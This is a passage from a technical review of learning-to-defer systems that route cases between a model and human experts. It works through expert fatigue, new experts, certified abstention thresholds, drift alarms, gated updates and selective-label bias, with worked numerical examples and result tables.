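FALCON learns such trade-offs by reinforcement learning on simulated sessions, with limits on how often it may defer. The table compares its results on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with those of the best of four methods that treat the expert's accuracy as constant. Each figure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, times 100, which is roughly the average accuracy, in percent, over all levels of coverage. In the last two columns, the methods trained on a broad mix of fatigue curves instead of the one used in the test.

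| Simulated expert | Best other method, same curve | FALCON, same curve | Best other method, mixed curves | FALCON, mixed curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

FALCON's lead is smallest when the expert hardly tires. Training on the exact fatigue curve made less than a point of difference, so FALCON doesn't need an individual's precise curve. On the study's three other image datasets, FALCON led the best alternative by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

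FALCON gets no feedback on whether the expert is right, so its gains come from patterns learned before deployment and a count that needs no labels. This is useful where outcomes take years to arrive, but the count will be misleading if fatigue develops differently than in the simulations. In the simulations, every case adds the same amount of fatigue, however difficult it is, and nobody recovers before the session ends, so FALCON would still treat a radiologist as tired after a real lunch break.

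The drift is also large. Under rapid fatigue, accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, whereas in the 1997 study it fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with that milder, real curve. FALCON again did best, although the answers were still simulated and the images showed colon tissue, not breasts.

### A new expert

A different radiologist may also come on duty. The rule is then fitted to the wrong person, and retraining it requires many answers from the new radiologist. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a rule on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small "context set" of images, each with its true label and the expert's answer. A radiologist could produce this set by reading some old images at the start of a shift.

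A neural network turns each entry into a vector and averages the vectors into a description of the expert, which the "defer" output uses along with the current image. A refined version gives more weight to entries that resemble the current image, so a generally weak expert can still receive the cases they are good at. Neither version changes the network's weights when a new expert arrives. Fine-tuning the rule on the context set instead is slower and did less well in the experiments.

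The context sets contained 50 answers each for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. Half of the experts in the tests had not appeared in training. The adaptive rule was clearly better than one based on the average expert when the experts' skills differed most, and its advantage shrank as their skills became more similar.

Fifty answers across ten classes give about five per class, too few to measure a real person's accuracy on each. They were enough here probably because the simulated experts were simple. On CIFAR-10, each expert was perfect on one class and had the same lower accuracy on all the others, so the network only needed to identify the perfect class. Real experts are less regular and may need larger sets.

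Two later methods try to get more from a small set of expert answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses an expert's few answers to predict where that expert would be right on the rest of the training data, then trains the deferral rule on these predictions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) lists the classes that remain plausible for a case and picks the expert with the best record on those classes, without training a rule. With only three relevant answers per expert, however, each expert can only have zero to three correct, so ties will be common.

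A new expert may also have strengths that no training expert had. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (ICLR 2026) traces failures with such experts to the way earlier networks represent classes. If training experts who were good at class 3 were usually worth consulting, the network may learn to defer to experts who are strong in class 3. That shortcut fails for an expert who is just as skilled, but in other classes.

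The identity-free design removes the class labels before the deferral decision. It first estimates the expert's accuracy on each class and the variance of that estimate. The deferral network then receives six numbers: the model's confidence in its own top class and in the expert's best class, and the expert's estimated accuracy and its variance for each of those two classes. Consistently renaming the classes doesn't change any of these numbers.

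The accuracy estimates are Bayesian. If the system starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, an expert with 12 right answers out of 15 gets an estimate of 76%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An expert with three out of three gets 80%, but with a standard deviation of 16 points. In training, the method uses a lower bound on the accuracy, so a short perfect record doesn't count for too much. A bound one standard deviation below the estimate would be 66% for the first expert and 64% for the second.

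According to Papernotes' third-party summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, the experiment on blood cell images used a context of 120 answers per expert. The new method's area under the system accuracy curve was 0.80 for experts with unfamiliar strengths and 0.81 for familiar kinds of expert, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 for Tailor and colleagues' method. On skin lesions, the new method led by 0.04 for unfamiliar experts and 0.02 for familiar ones. On ImageNet-16H, which contains real people's answers, it reached 0.66, and the better version of Tailor and colleagues' method reached 0.63. For simulated experts with steadier skills, all methods did about equally well.

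The paper's guarantee requires far more than 120 answers in total. By its formula, identifying an expert's best class among ten with 95% certainty takes about 300 answers per class when that class is 20 points ahead of the next, although such bounds are usually conservative.

A context set describes the expert at one moment and contains little information about fatigue. In Zhang and colleagues' main test on CIFAR-100, Tailor and colleagues' method scored 71.0, an ordinary deferral rule 70.9 and FALCON 74.0. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) introduced another Bayesian method for unseen experts, which scored 66.3. Operators could refresh the context set with the expert's latest checked answers, but these would come only from deferred cases. Such cases are usually harder than average, so the expert could look less accurate than they are.

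### Learning about one expert from another

The systems above need either answers from the expert in question or a pattern learned in advance. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one expert's answers to update the estimates for others. In each round, the system issues its own forecast or pays a fee for an expert's. The true value arrives afterwards either way, but the system sees an expert's forecast only if it consulted that expert. It also has an archive of past forecasts from every expert who was available at the time.

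The system learns a model from the archive. The model has a shared hidden state, which represents influences common to all the experts, and a private hidden state for each expert. A hidden regime, which can switch from round to round, determines how these states change. After deployment, the model's parameters stay fixed, but the system keeps updating its estimates of the states and the regime.

Suppose it consults forecaster A but not forecaster B. Within one regime, B's expected forecast and its variance change as follows:

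new mean of B = old mean of B + (covariance of A and B / variance of A) × (A's forecast − A's expected forecast)

new variance of B = old variance of B − (covariance of A and B)² / variance of A

If both variances are 4 and the covariance is 3.2, and A's forecast is 2 degrees higher than expected, B's expected forecast rises by 3.2/4 × 2 = 1.6 degrees. The variance of B's forecast falls from 4 to 4 − 3.2²/4 = 1.44. Since the true temperature is known by then, the system can also estimate the error in B's forecast without observing that forecast. If the covariance is zero, A's forecast doesn't change the estimate for B.

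The tests used three real time series, with four experts for each. They compared the method with eight bandit methods that had the same archive, measuring squared error plus fees.

| Series | State-space router | Best bandit method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.954 | 0.966 | 1.2% |
| Jena | 2.502 | 2.768 | 9.6% |
| Melbourne | 2.321 | 2.360 | 1.7% |

In Delhi, where consultations had a fee, the system paid for only eight consultations in 472 rounds. In Jena and Melbourne, consultations were free and the system always consulted an expert, so its advantage there came from choosing the right one. When the researchers raised the fee in Jena in steps, consultation fell from 100% of rounds to none.

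The results do not show how much of the advantage comes from feedback after deployment, because there was no run without it. One comparison suggests that updating the estimates for absent experts contributes little. When experts left and returned in the Jena experiment, keeping and updating their old estimates gave a cost of 2.906, compared with 2.915 for resetting them and 3.089 for the best competitor.

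All the experts were simple regression models fitted to the early part of each series. Their accuracy changes because the series changes, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of tiredness. If two radiologists both struggle with a new machine, one's errors help predict the other's, but one's answers won't reveal that the other slept badly.

### Why a recovery can go unnoticed

Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert has recovered. This is the counterpart of the trap that KL-PBD avoids, but here the lasting error is an underestimate of the expert's accuracy. An overestimate leads to more deferrals, whose outcomes correct it.

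Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of images when rested and 75% when tired, and the system defers half of all images to a rested radiologist but only 5% to a tired one. Someone checks every deferred answer immediately. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the radiologist is rested by 0.95/0.75, or 1.27, and each error divides them by 5. Starting from even odds, the system needs on average about 13 checked answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the radiologist is tired. This takes about 26 images, because the system is still deferring half of them.

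After lunch the radiologist is rested again. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 that the radiologist's accuracy has recovered takes about 21 checked answers, even if the system restarts from even odds. At a deferral rate of 5%, that means about 420 images, and the shift may be over by then. If the system has stopped deferring altogether, it gets no more answers from the radiologist and can't detect the recovery.

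A rule that has learned the daily pattern can resume deferring after lunch without feedback, but only if the expert's accuracy recovers when expected. When Mou and colleagues tested brief, unexpected drops in accuracy, the gains returned to normal within the next five cases. The drops were probably too short and shallow to make the rule stop deferring, so these tests don't show whether it would resume after an unexpected recovery.

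New experts can run into the same difficulty. When Tailor and colleagues gave their network an empty context set, the model answered nearly 99% of cases itself. They consider this a safe default, but a new radiologist without a context set would have almost no chance to build up a record.

Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring extra cases. This resembles the exploration used by Dang and colleagues, whose regret bounds allow the set of experts to change. In the example, sending the radiologist a random 10% of the images that the model would otherwise keep raises the deferral rate to 14.5%, and the system detects the recovery after about 145 images instead of 420. If the model is right on 90% of those images, the extra readings add about 1.4 errors per 100 images while the radiologist is still tired.

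Alternatively, the radiologist could read about 20 old images with known diagnoses after each break, much as Tailor and colleagues propose for the start of a shift. This puts no patient at risk, and the outcomes are available immediately. But it takes some of the radiologist's time, and people may read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

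## Controlled experiments: certified thresholds, alarms and tested updates

Many of the repairs described so far move a threshold. That works only while the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and two studies found that confidence separates the two less well as the inputs shift. Other researchers have tried to limit the damage with alarms, thresholds that must pass a statistical test, and updates that operators keep only if they help on held-out cases.

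### When confidence stops separating errors

Rabanser and Papernot compared classifiers with an ideal that ranks every correct answer ahead of every error. As corruption of CIFAR-10 images increased, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal. The gap also mattered on Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers for satellite images on the outputs of 16 frozen image networks. They added artificial cloud to the test images and let each classifier abstain on the 10% of images it was least confident about. As the cloud thickened, the gain in accuracy from abstaining fell to zero.

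Part of this decline is arithmetic, because abstaining on 10% of cases can raise an accuracy of a by at most a/9. Abstaining can therefore help an inaccurate model only a little, even with a perfect ordering. A fairer measure is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is zero for an ideal ordering and −a log a for a random one. The last row of the table uses these two values as a scale, and is approximate because it relies on accuracies averaged over networks and datasets.

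| | Clear images | Cloud, level 3 of 5 | Cloud, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Largest possible gain from abstaining on 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Excess area | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Quality of the ordering (random = 0%, ideal = 100%) | 74% | 49% | 29% |

Confidence therefore became much less useful for ranking cases. At the highest cloud level, nearly every image should go to an expert, but a fixed threshold would not send them because calibration errors had risen to between 32% and 82%. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not help. A Gaussian-process classifier, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

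Deferring by a poor confidence score can still work better than using a learned deferral rule. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) added noise and blur to eye images and found that deferral by model uncertainty behaved better than learned deferral. The learned methods became more sensitive to the deferral cost setting, which makes them harder to tune for an unseen shift.

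### Certifying a threshold

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a certified threshold, alarms and tested updates in one system. The system uses small language models to choose from a list of options, such as the possible topics of a news item. It can abstain, but no expert then answers those cases.

A learned score estimates the risk that an answer is wrong. It is a logistic regression on signals such as the model's top probability, the gap between that and the second-highest probability, and the number of options. For the smaller model, the signals also include whether the answer stays the same when the options are reordered.

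The threshold on this score comes from Learn-then-Test, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021:

1. Developers split labelled data into two halves.
2. On the first half, they fit the risk score and propose candidate thresholds, ordered from strict to permissive.
3. On the second half, they test the candidates in that order. For each one, they count the errors among the cases the model would answer and calculate a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate. The candidate passes if the bound is below the target.
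4. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the system abstains on everything.

Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the model would answer 200 of the test cases. A threshold passes only if the model makes at most 14 errors on those cases, an observed error rate of 7%. For a target of 5%, the limit is five errors, or 2.5%.

Testing several thresholds would normally require a correction, because one that is too risky might pass by luck. Stopping at the first failure makes the correction unnecessary. The procedure can certify a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold on the list passes, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

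The certificate holds for new cases that are exchangeable with the test cases, which roughly means that they come from the same population. A shift breaks this condition. The certificate also doesn't cover the experts' errors, as is true of any limit on selective risk.

### Error rates on shifted tasks

To prepare for shifts, Saeed and colleagues pooled ordinary certification data with data from two unrelated tasks. They tested the system in nine shifted settings with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests per model. The settings included bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets, exam questions, news with skewed topic frequencies, and altered lists of options. The table shows the results for a target of 10%, with the 0.6-billion-parameter model first in each cell and the 4-billion-parameter model second.

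| Rule | Coverage | Average error rate on answers | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, pooled certification | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |
| Learned uncertainty score, pooled certification | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Full system, with routing by drift | 33% / 60% | 5.2% / 6.2% | 4 / 6 |
| Full score, strictest threshold for every input | 33% / 53% | 5.8% / 3.8% | 3 / 2 |

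A conformal prediction set lists the labels that remain plausible, and here the model answered only if the set contained a single label. The conformal guarantee covers how often the set includes the true label, not the error rate among answered cases, so the violations are unsurprising.

The learned score was much safer than maximum probability on the smaller model and slightly safer on the larger one. Within a task, the two scores ranked right answers above wrong ones almost equally well. The difference in safety probably comes from applying a single threshold across tasks, because a top probability of 60% means something different with 77 options than with two.

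Three to five violations in 27 tests is close to the 2.7 the certificate would permit without any shift, since it allows a 10% chance of failure. But a setting where the system answers nothing can't count as a violation. In simulated streams from the first training run, the learned score kept both models from answering any bank requests or tweets. Abstaining was correct in these cases, because even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers on these tasks were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

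The safety also reduced coverage even when the inputs had not shifted. With the learned uncertainty score and pooled certification, the smaller model answered 59% of ordinary inputs and the larger one answered 89%.

The full system had no violations at a target of 5%, but this tells us little because it mostly abstained. It answered 0.0% of shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one, and in five of six runs it abstained on all ordinary inputs. The second half of the data had only 400 ordinary cases, too few to certify 5% unless the answers were nearly free of errors.

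Routing inputs by drift had little effect. The system measured how far each input lay from known data and applied a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs, but the threshold certified on the two unrelated tasks was rarely the stricter one. At a 10% target, routing did not change the number of violations on either model. Distance alone predicted errors barely better than chance. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some exam questions that looked familiar. Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

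All these results are for models that the team had first fine-tuned and recalibrated. On the untuned versions of both models, the full system certified no threshold at targets of 10% or below, whereas with maximum probability the models answered 24% and 53% of shifted inputs. Maximum probability had no violations on the larger model but seven on the smaller one. The case for the learned score is therefore weaker for an operator who can't retune the model.

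### Detecting a change in the stream

Besides judging single cases, the system watches the stream with three kinds of detector:

- CUSUM keeps a running total of how far a signal, such as the risk score, exceeds its usual level. After each case it adds the excess in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it turns negative. A small but lasting rise therefore accumulates until it triggers the alarm.
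- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of the risk score in the latest 25 cases with its usual distribution.
- A chi-squared test compares how often the model has predicted each label in the latest 50 cases with the usual frequencies.

The table shows the percentage of streams in which each detector flagged a complete switch to shifted data within 200 cases, for the smaller and larger models.

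| Detector | New subject area | Requests outside the options | Class frequencies | Altered option lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, maximum probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 |
| CUSUM, distance from known inputs | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, risk score | 97 / 99 | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 33 |
| Chi-squared, predicted labels | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 |

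Only the predicted-label test detected changes in class frequencies, after about 36 cases on average. The other detectors missed them because each input still looked ordinary and the model's confidence had not changed.

These frequency changes were extreme, with imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. In screening, if a classifier flags 80% of cancers and 10% of healthy women, doubling the cancer rate from 1.7% to 3.4% raises the expected number of flags among 50 images from 5.6 to 6.2. No test could reliably detect so small a change from 50 images. The difference would reach three standard errors only with about 6,000 images.

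An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. The predicted-label test responded to new subject areas about as often as to changed class frequencies, so an update made after an alarm could still correct for the wrong kind of shift.

### Accepting an update only after a gain

When a labelled batch from a new setting arrives, the system retrains part of the model on it, mixed with stored examples from earlier settings. It then compares the updated and current models on 80 held-out cases, counting only those where exactly one model is right. The system keeps the update if a sign test gives a probability below 10% that the updated model would win at least that many of the counted cases by chance, and if accuracy on earlier settings falls by no more than 5 points.

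Suppose the two models differ on ten of the 80 cases, and the updated model is right on eight of them. The probability of it being right on at least eight by chance is 5.5%, so the system accepts the update, and the gain is 7.5 percentage points. If they differ on 20 cases and the updated model is right on 13, the gain is the same, but the probability is 13% and the system rejects the update.

Saeed and colleagues ran each model through four stages: bank requests, a control stage with no shift, financial tweets, and requests outside the options. On the smaller model, their method reached a final accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other training methods. Most of the gain came from bank requests. Removing the replay of old examples lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while removing the acceptance test lowered it by 1.2. The test was mainly useful at the control stage, where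 it rejected the unnecessary update in every run.

On the larger model, the system finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the other methods. It rejected the update for tweets in all three runs because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to confirm with 80 cases. If an update truly adds 5 points and the models differ on 20% of cases, the update needs about 360 held-out cases for an 80% chance of passing.

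The test's criterion also matters. An earlier version adapted only if the model had become worse. It therefore never adapted to requests outside the options, where accuracy had not dropped but the model could still improve a lot. On the smaller model, that version finished 4.6 points lower.

Higher accuracy did not always reduce the number of abstentions. The smaller model's accuracy on bank requests rose from about 19% to 55% after adaptation, but the model still had no certified threshold at a 10% target. A deferral system would have sent every request to experts both before and after the update.

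Each stage used 560 labelled cases: 300 for training, 80 for the acceptance test, 20 for later checks and 160 for setting a new threshold. Test-time adaptation, by contrast, has no labels. A system that gets labels only for deferred cases would also lack a suitable held-out set, because an update that helps on those cases could make results worse on the cases the model answers. To get one, experts would have to label a random sample of all arriving cases.

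### Monitoring a model that adapts without labels

Schirmer and colleagues monitor models that adapt using unlabelled inputs. They raise an alarm when they can show that the model's average error since deployment exceeds its error on old data by more than a tolerance, usually 5 percentage points. Without labels they can't observe the new errors, so they calculate a lower bound on the error rate from the share of cases on which the model is uncertain.

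For any model, the following holds exactly:

error rate = share flagged as uncertain − share flagged but correct + share unflagged but wrong

The first term, the share of images flagged, needs no labels. The method replaces the second, the share flagged but correct, with its value on old labelled data, and drops the third, the share unflagged but wrong. The result is a valid lower bound on the error rate if the average share flagged but correct has not grown by more than the share unflagged but wrong. For example, if the model flags 35% of new images and 4% of old images were flagged but correct, the lower bound is 31%.

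This assumption can fail if a new machine makes the model less confident about images it still classifies correctly. If 20% of images are flagged but correct and there are no errors among the unflagged images, the true error rate is 15%, so the lower bound of 31% is false. If the model instead makes many confident errors, the bound is valid but too low to trigger the alarm. Checking the assumption requires labels from after the change, which the method was meant to avoid.

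Under this assumption and with independent data, the probability of any false alarm is at most 20% with the paper's settings, however long the run. Saeed and colleagues' detectors offer less protection against false alarms. They were calibrated to raise false alarms in at most 5% of short simulated streams, and the observed rates ranged from 2% to 10%, so a long deployment would produce repeated false alarms.

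Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled cases from the old data. Under the strongest image noise, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods they tested. It did not sound on unchanged images, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. When the team made a model collapse by setting its learning rate too high, the alarm sounded soon after the error rate exceeded the tolerance.

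The method failed when adaptation changed only the network's last layer, because uncertainty varied too little between cases. Measuring how far an image lay from the nearest class's typical features worked better. The assumption also failed throughout for a frozen model under the strongest noise, because the method adjusts its uncertainty cut-off only when the model changes. The method in its present form is therefore less suitable for a frozen system.

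An error rate averaged since deployment also reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 900 steps and then jumps to 40%. The average passes 15% only after another 180 steps, even if every label is known.

### Thresholds that follow observed errors

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts a threshold after every case. The system builds a conformal prediction set, checks whether the set contained the true label, and updates the miss rate it aims for:

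new aim = old aim + g × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and g is the step size. A lower aim produces larger sets. With a target of 10% and g = 0.01, each miss lowers the aim by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so the two balance at nine successes per miss. Over 10,000 cases, the average miss rate is within about 1 percentage point of the target however the data change, so the data need not be exchangeable.

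The method requires the system to see every outcome, and with two classes it fails if feedback comes only from deferred cases. Suppose the model answers when the set contains one label and defers when it contains both. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so every outcome the system observes counts as a success and raises the aim by 0.1 percentage points. If the model is wrong on 20% of calibration images, the aim rises from 10% to 20% after about 100 deferrals. By then almost every set contains a single label, so the model answers nearly everything. It gives wrong answers on 20% of all images instead of 10%, and the system no longer receives the feedback that could reveal this.

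Reviewing a random 5% of the cases the model answers, and counting each 20 times, removes the bias. But one discovered miss would then shift the aim by about 0.2, so the operator needs a much smaller step size, which makes the threshold adapt more slowly.

Outcomes may also arrive too late. *conformal prediction and people* (2024) points out that operators often can't calibrate adaptively because they don't see the true outcome immediately. In fraud detection, some outcomes never arrive, because nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, is designed around this problem. It records the true outcome of every payment, including blocked ones, so researchers can test how well a guarantee holds when those outcomes are missing.

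### Switching policy on unfamiliar cases

A system can also change how it routes a case instead of changing a threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) choose between deferral policies according to epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to a lack of relevant training data. In fraud detection, both of their methods outperformed existing ones and improved calibration.

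A master's thesis by Pearson (2024) with the same main title describes two such methods. One combines the model's output with an estimate of the density of training data around a case, which lowers confidence where data are sparse. The other uses conformal prediction to check whether a case resembles the training data. If it does, it goes through ordinary learning to defer. Otherwise it goes straight to a human, because the system's estimates of who would do better are unreliable for unfamiliar cases. An optimiser then assigns cases within each person's capacity, taking into account how serious different mistakes are.

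Saeed and colleagues found that distance from known data barely predicts errors, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two approaches use distance differently. An unfamiliar case can be easy, and sending it to a human then wastes a review but needn't cause an error. The policy helps if people handle unfamiliar cases better than the model does. Pearson's thesis used synthetic experts and injected noise to create the shift, so it can't establish that real fraud analysts would handle them better.

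*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* applies a similar idea to the deferral rule. The rule can return a set of options instead of a single instruction, which shows that the routing decision is in doubt. An operator could consider those cases for extra review.

### What to do after an alarm

The operator can defer more cases, stop updating the model, return to an earlier version, or collect labels. Saeed and colleagues tested deferring more cases by switching to a stricter threshold. The table compares streams that used this switch with streams that used the learned uncertainty score and its fixed threshold. The two systems also used somewhat different scores, so the alarm may not explain all of the difference in results.

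| Stream after the change | Cases not answered, per 1,000 | Streams with an error rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, smaller model | 818 → 908 | 98% → 44% |
| Exam questions, larger model | 335 → 407 | 100% → 84% |
| News with very skewed topics, larger model | 65 → 137 | 20% → 0% |
| Requests outside the options, smaller model | 860 → 954 | 20% → 38% |

The stricter threshold worked on the skewed news, but it would have doubled the experts' workload. On requests that fit none of the options, it increased the workload without making the remaining answers safer. Deferring more helps only if the model's errors are concentrated among the cases it defers, and heavy distribution shift weakens that concentration.

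Zhang and colleagues treat fatigue as a result of workload, so the extra work from a long alarm could also make experts less accurate on the cases it sends them. Where reviews have a time limit, exceeding the experts' capacity can cancel the benefit of deferring more cases. In *PixSim*, for example, a suspicious payment goes through if no analyst reviews it within the holding period.

Stopping updates adds no work for experts and prevents further damage from adaptation, but it leaves a collapsed model in use. Returning to an earlier version fixes a collapse if the operator also restores that version's deferral rule. If the inputs caused the problem, however, going back can make things worse. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests with gradually increasing noise, the adapted model stayed within the error limit longer than the original, so returning to the original after the alarm would have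 raised the error rate.

Labels can show which of these situations applies. Suppose a service handles 1,000 images a day and the model answers 700 of them. If a stricter threshold lowers that number to 500, radiologists must read 200 more images every day until someone clears the alarm. Reviewing a random sample of 200 images that the model answers takes the same effort, but only once. The operator can then run the current and earlier versions on those images and compare both with the radiologists' readings, though some diagnoses will take longer to confirm. A reasonable order would be to stop updates immediately, defer more cases as far as capacity allows, and use the first reviewed sample to decide whether to return to an earlier version, retrain or resume.

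## Evidence from human decision records and deployed systems

Hospitals, courts and online platforms keep large records of past human decisions, which are usually the cheapest data for refitting a deferral rule. These records show what the expert decided, but often not whether the expert was right.

### When the expert's answer is the label

If a system treats the expert's answer as the truth, as Saketos and colleagues' algorithm does, the expert's measured accuracy is 100% by construction.

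Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of 1,000 images and the model on 85%, with independent errors and two possible labels. Both are right on 680 images, only the model on 170, only the radiologist on 120, and neither on 30. They agree on 710 images, so if the radiologist's recorded decisions are treated as correct, the model's measured accuracy is 71% and the radiologist's is 100%. A rule refitted to these records would defer all such images to the radiologist unless the penalty for a consultation exceeded 0.29 times the penalty for an error. The model is actually more accurate by 5 points and should keep the images even if consultations carried no penalty. The same bias favours deferral for any kind of case on which the two often disagree.

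Such records also hide expert drift. If the radiologist tires and their true accuracy drops to 70%, their recorded accuracy stays at 100%, while the model's recorded accuracy falls from 71% to 64% because the two disagree more often. The refitted rule would then send the tired radiologist even more images.

Labels from a second reader can help, depending on whether the two readers make the same mistakes:

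| Source of the label | Radiologist's measured accuracy | Model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 80% | 85% |
| The radiologist's own answer | 100% | 71% |
| Second reader, 80% accurate, independent errors | 68% | 71% |
| Second reader, 80% accurate, repeats half of the radiologist's errors | 80% | 71% |

An independent second reader restores the right order but shrinks the gap from 5 points to 3. In general, a second reader with accuracy r multiplies the gap by 2r − 1. Real readers may well miss the same faint tumours, and in the last row these shared misses make the weaker reader look better by 9 points.

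Later outcomes don't depend on any reader's opinion. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up and found that the first readers had caught 43.7% of cancers and Google's model 54.1%. Specificity was 95.2% for the readers and 94.3% for the model. The model also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds in women whom screening had cleared. These detections would have counted as false alarms if the screening decisions had been used as labels. Outcomes take a long time to collect, however, and some of the cancers may have started after the mammogram, so no reader could have seen them.

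An audit of a random sample is faster. A panel of specialists checks the model's and a radiologist's answers on cases from both the kept and the deferred group. In the example, the audit needs about 440 images for a 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap to exclude zero. Images on which the model and radiologist agree don't affect the gap, so the panel can skip them and check only about 130. However, the radiologist still has to read all 440, and the panel then misses cases where the model and radiologist give the same wrong answer.

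### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Even records with real outcomes can mislead. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Deferred-only feedback lacks labels for cases that no human decided, but here the labels depend on the decision itself, so some would be missing even if a judge decided every case.

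Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of those (15%) fail to appear. If the judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 10.5% to 40.5%, because nobody knows what the other 300 would have done. A model trained on the 700 estimates the risk of people judges choose to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) addresses this problem. If judges detain people who seem evasive in court, and the records omit this, the model will underestimate the risk of defendants who look similar on paper.

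*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values from such data if the decision maker saw more than the records contain. A single estimate requires that outcomes be missing at random among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case have some chance of a recorded outcome.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, instead uses the differences between judges. Suppose two judges receive comparable sets of 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 150 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 90 fail to appear. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and detains the riskiest 200, leaving 700 released. If 80 of those 200 had failed to appear, 70 failures remain, fewer than the strict judge's 90. Every outcome in this comparison is known, even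 if the judges used unrecorded information. But the method can only test policies at least as strict as the most lenient judge, and it can't measure the benefit of releasing anyone that judge detained. The method might also work in screening, starting from the radiologist who recalls the most women, if radiologists read comparable lists.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new estimation methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them in criminal justice.

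### Reweighting logged decisions

Some decisions have no correct label, only a result. A lender offers an interest rate and later makes a profit or a loss, and never learns what another rate would have brought. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, train a deferral system on such records. Each logged case adds this amount to the quantity that training maximises:

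d × (r − C) + (1 − d) × r × π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

Here d is the probability that the system sends the case to a human, r is the recorded result, and C is the cost of the human's time. The model would take the logged action a with probability π(a | x), and the human would take it with probability π₀(a | x). The first part credits the human with the recorded result. The second part is importance weighting, as in Dang and colleagues' bandit algorithm, except that developers must estimate π₀ from the records.

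Suppose 100 similar customers complain. Staff offer a refund to 80 of them, of whom 56 remain customers, and a voucher to the other 20, of whom 18 remain, so 74 stay in total. The estimate for a model that always offers a voucher counts only those 18, each with a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, which gives an estimated 90 customers kept. The system would therefore leave such complaints to the model.

This conclusion holds only if no unrecorded information influenced both the choice and the result. Suppose staff offered vouchers to customers who sounded relaxed on the phone, and a voucher would have kept only 60% of the others. The model would then keep 18 + 48 = 66 customers, eight fewer than the staff. The assumption conflicts with one of the best reasons to defer to a person, which is that the person knows something the model doesn't. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that giving their experts side information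 would violate this assumption.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) relaxes the assumption by limiting how far unrecorded information can shift the odds of a decision. If the records suggest that staff offer a voucher half the time, and the limit is a factor of two, the true probability lies between 33% and 67%. The weight is then between 1.5 and 3 instead of 2, and developers can look for a policy that does well across that range. The limit itself can't be estimated from the data, so someone has to judge it.

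### What the reweighting experiments found

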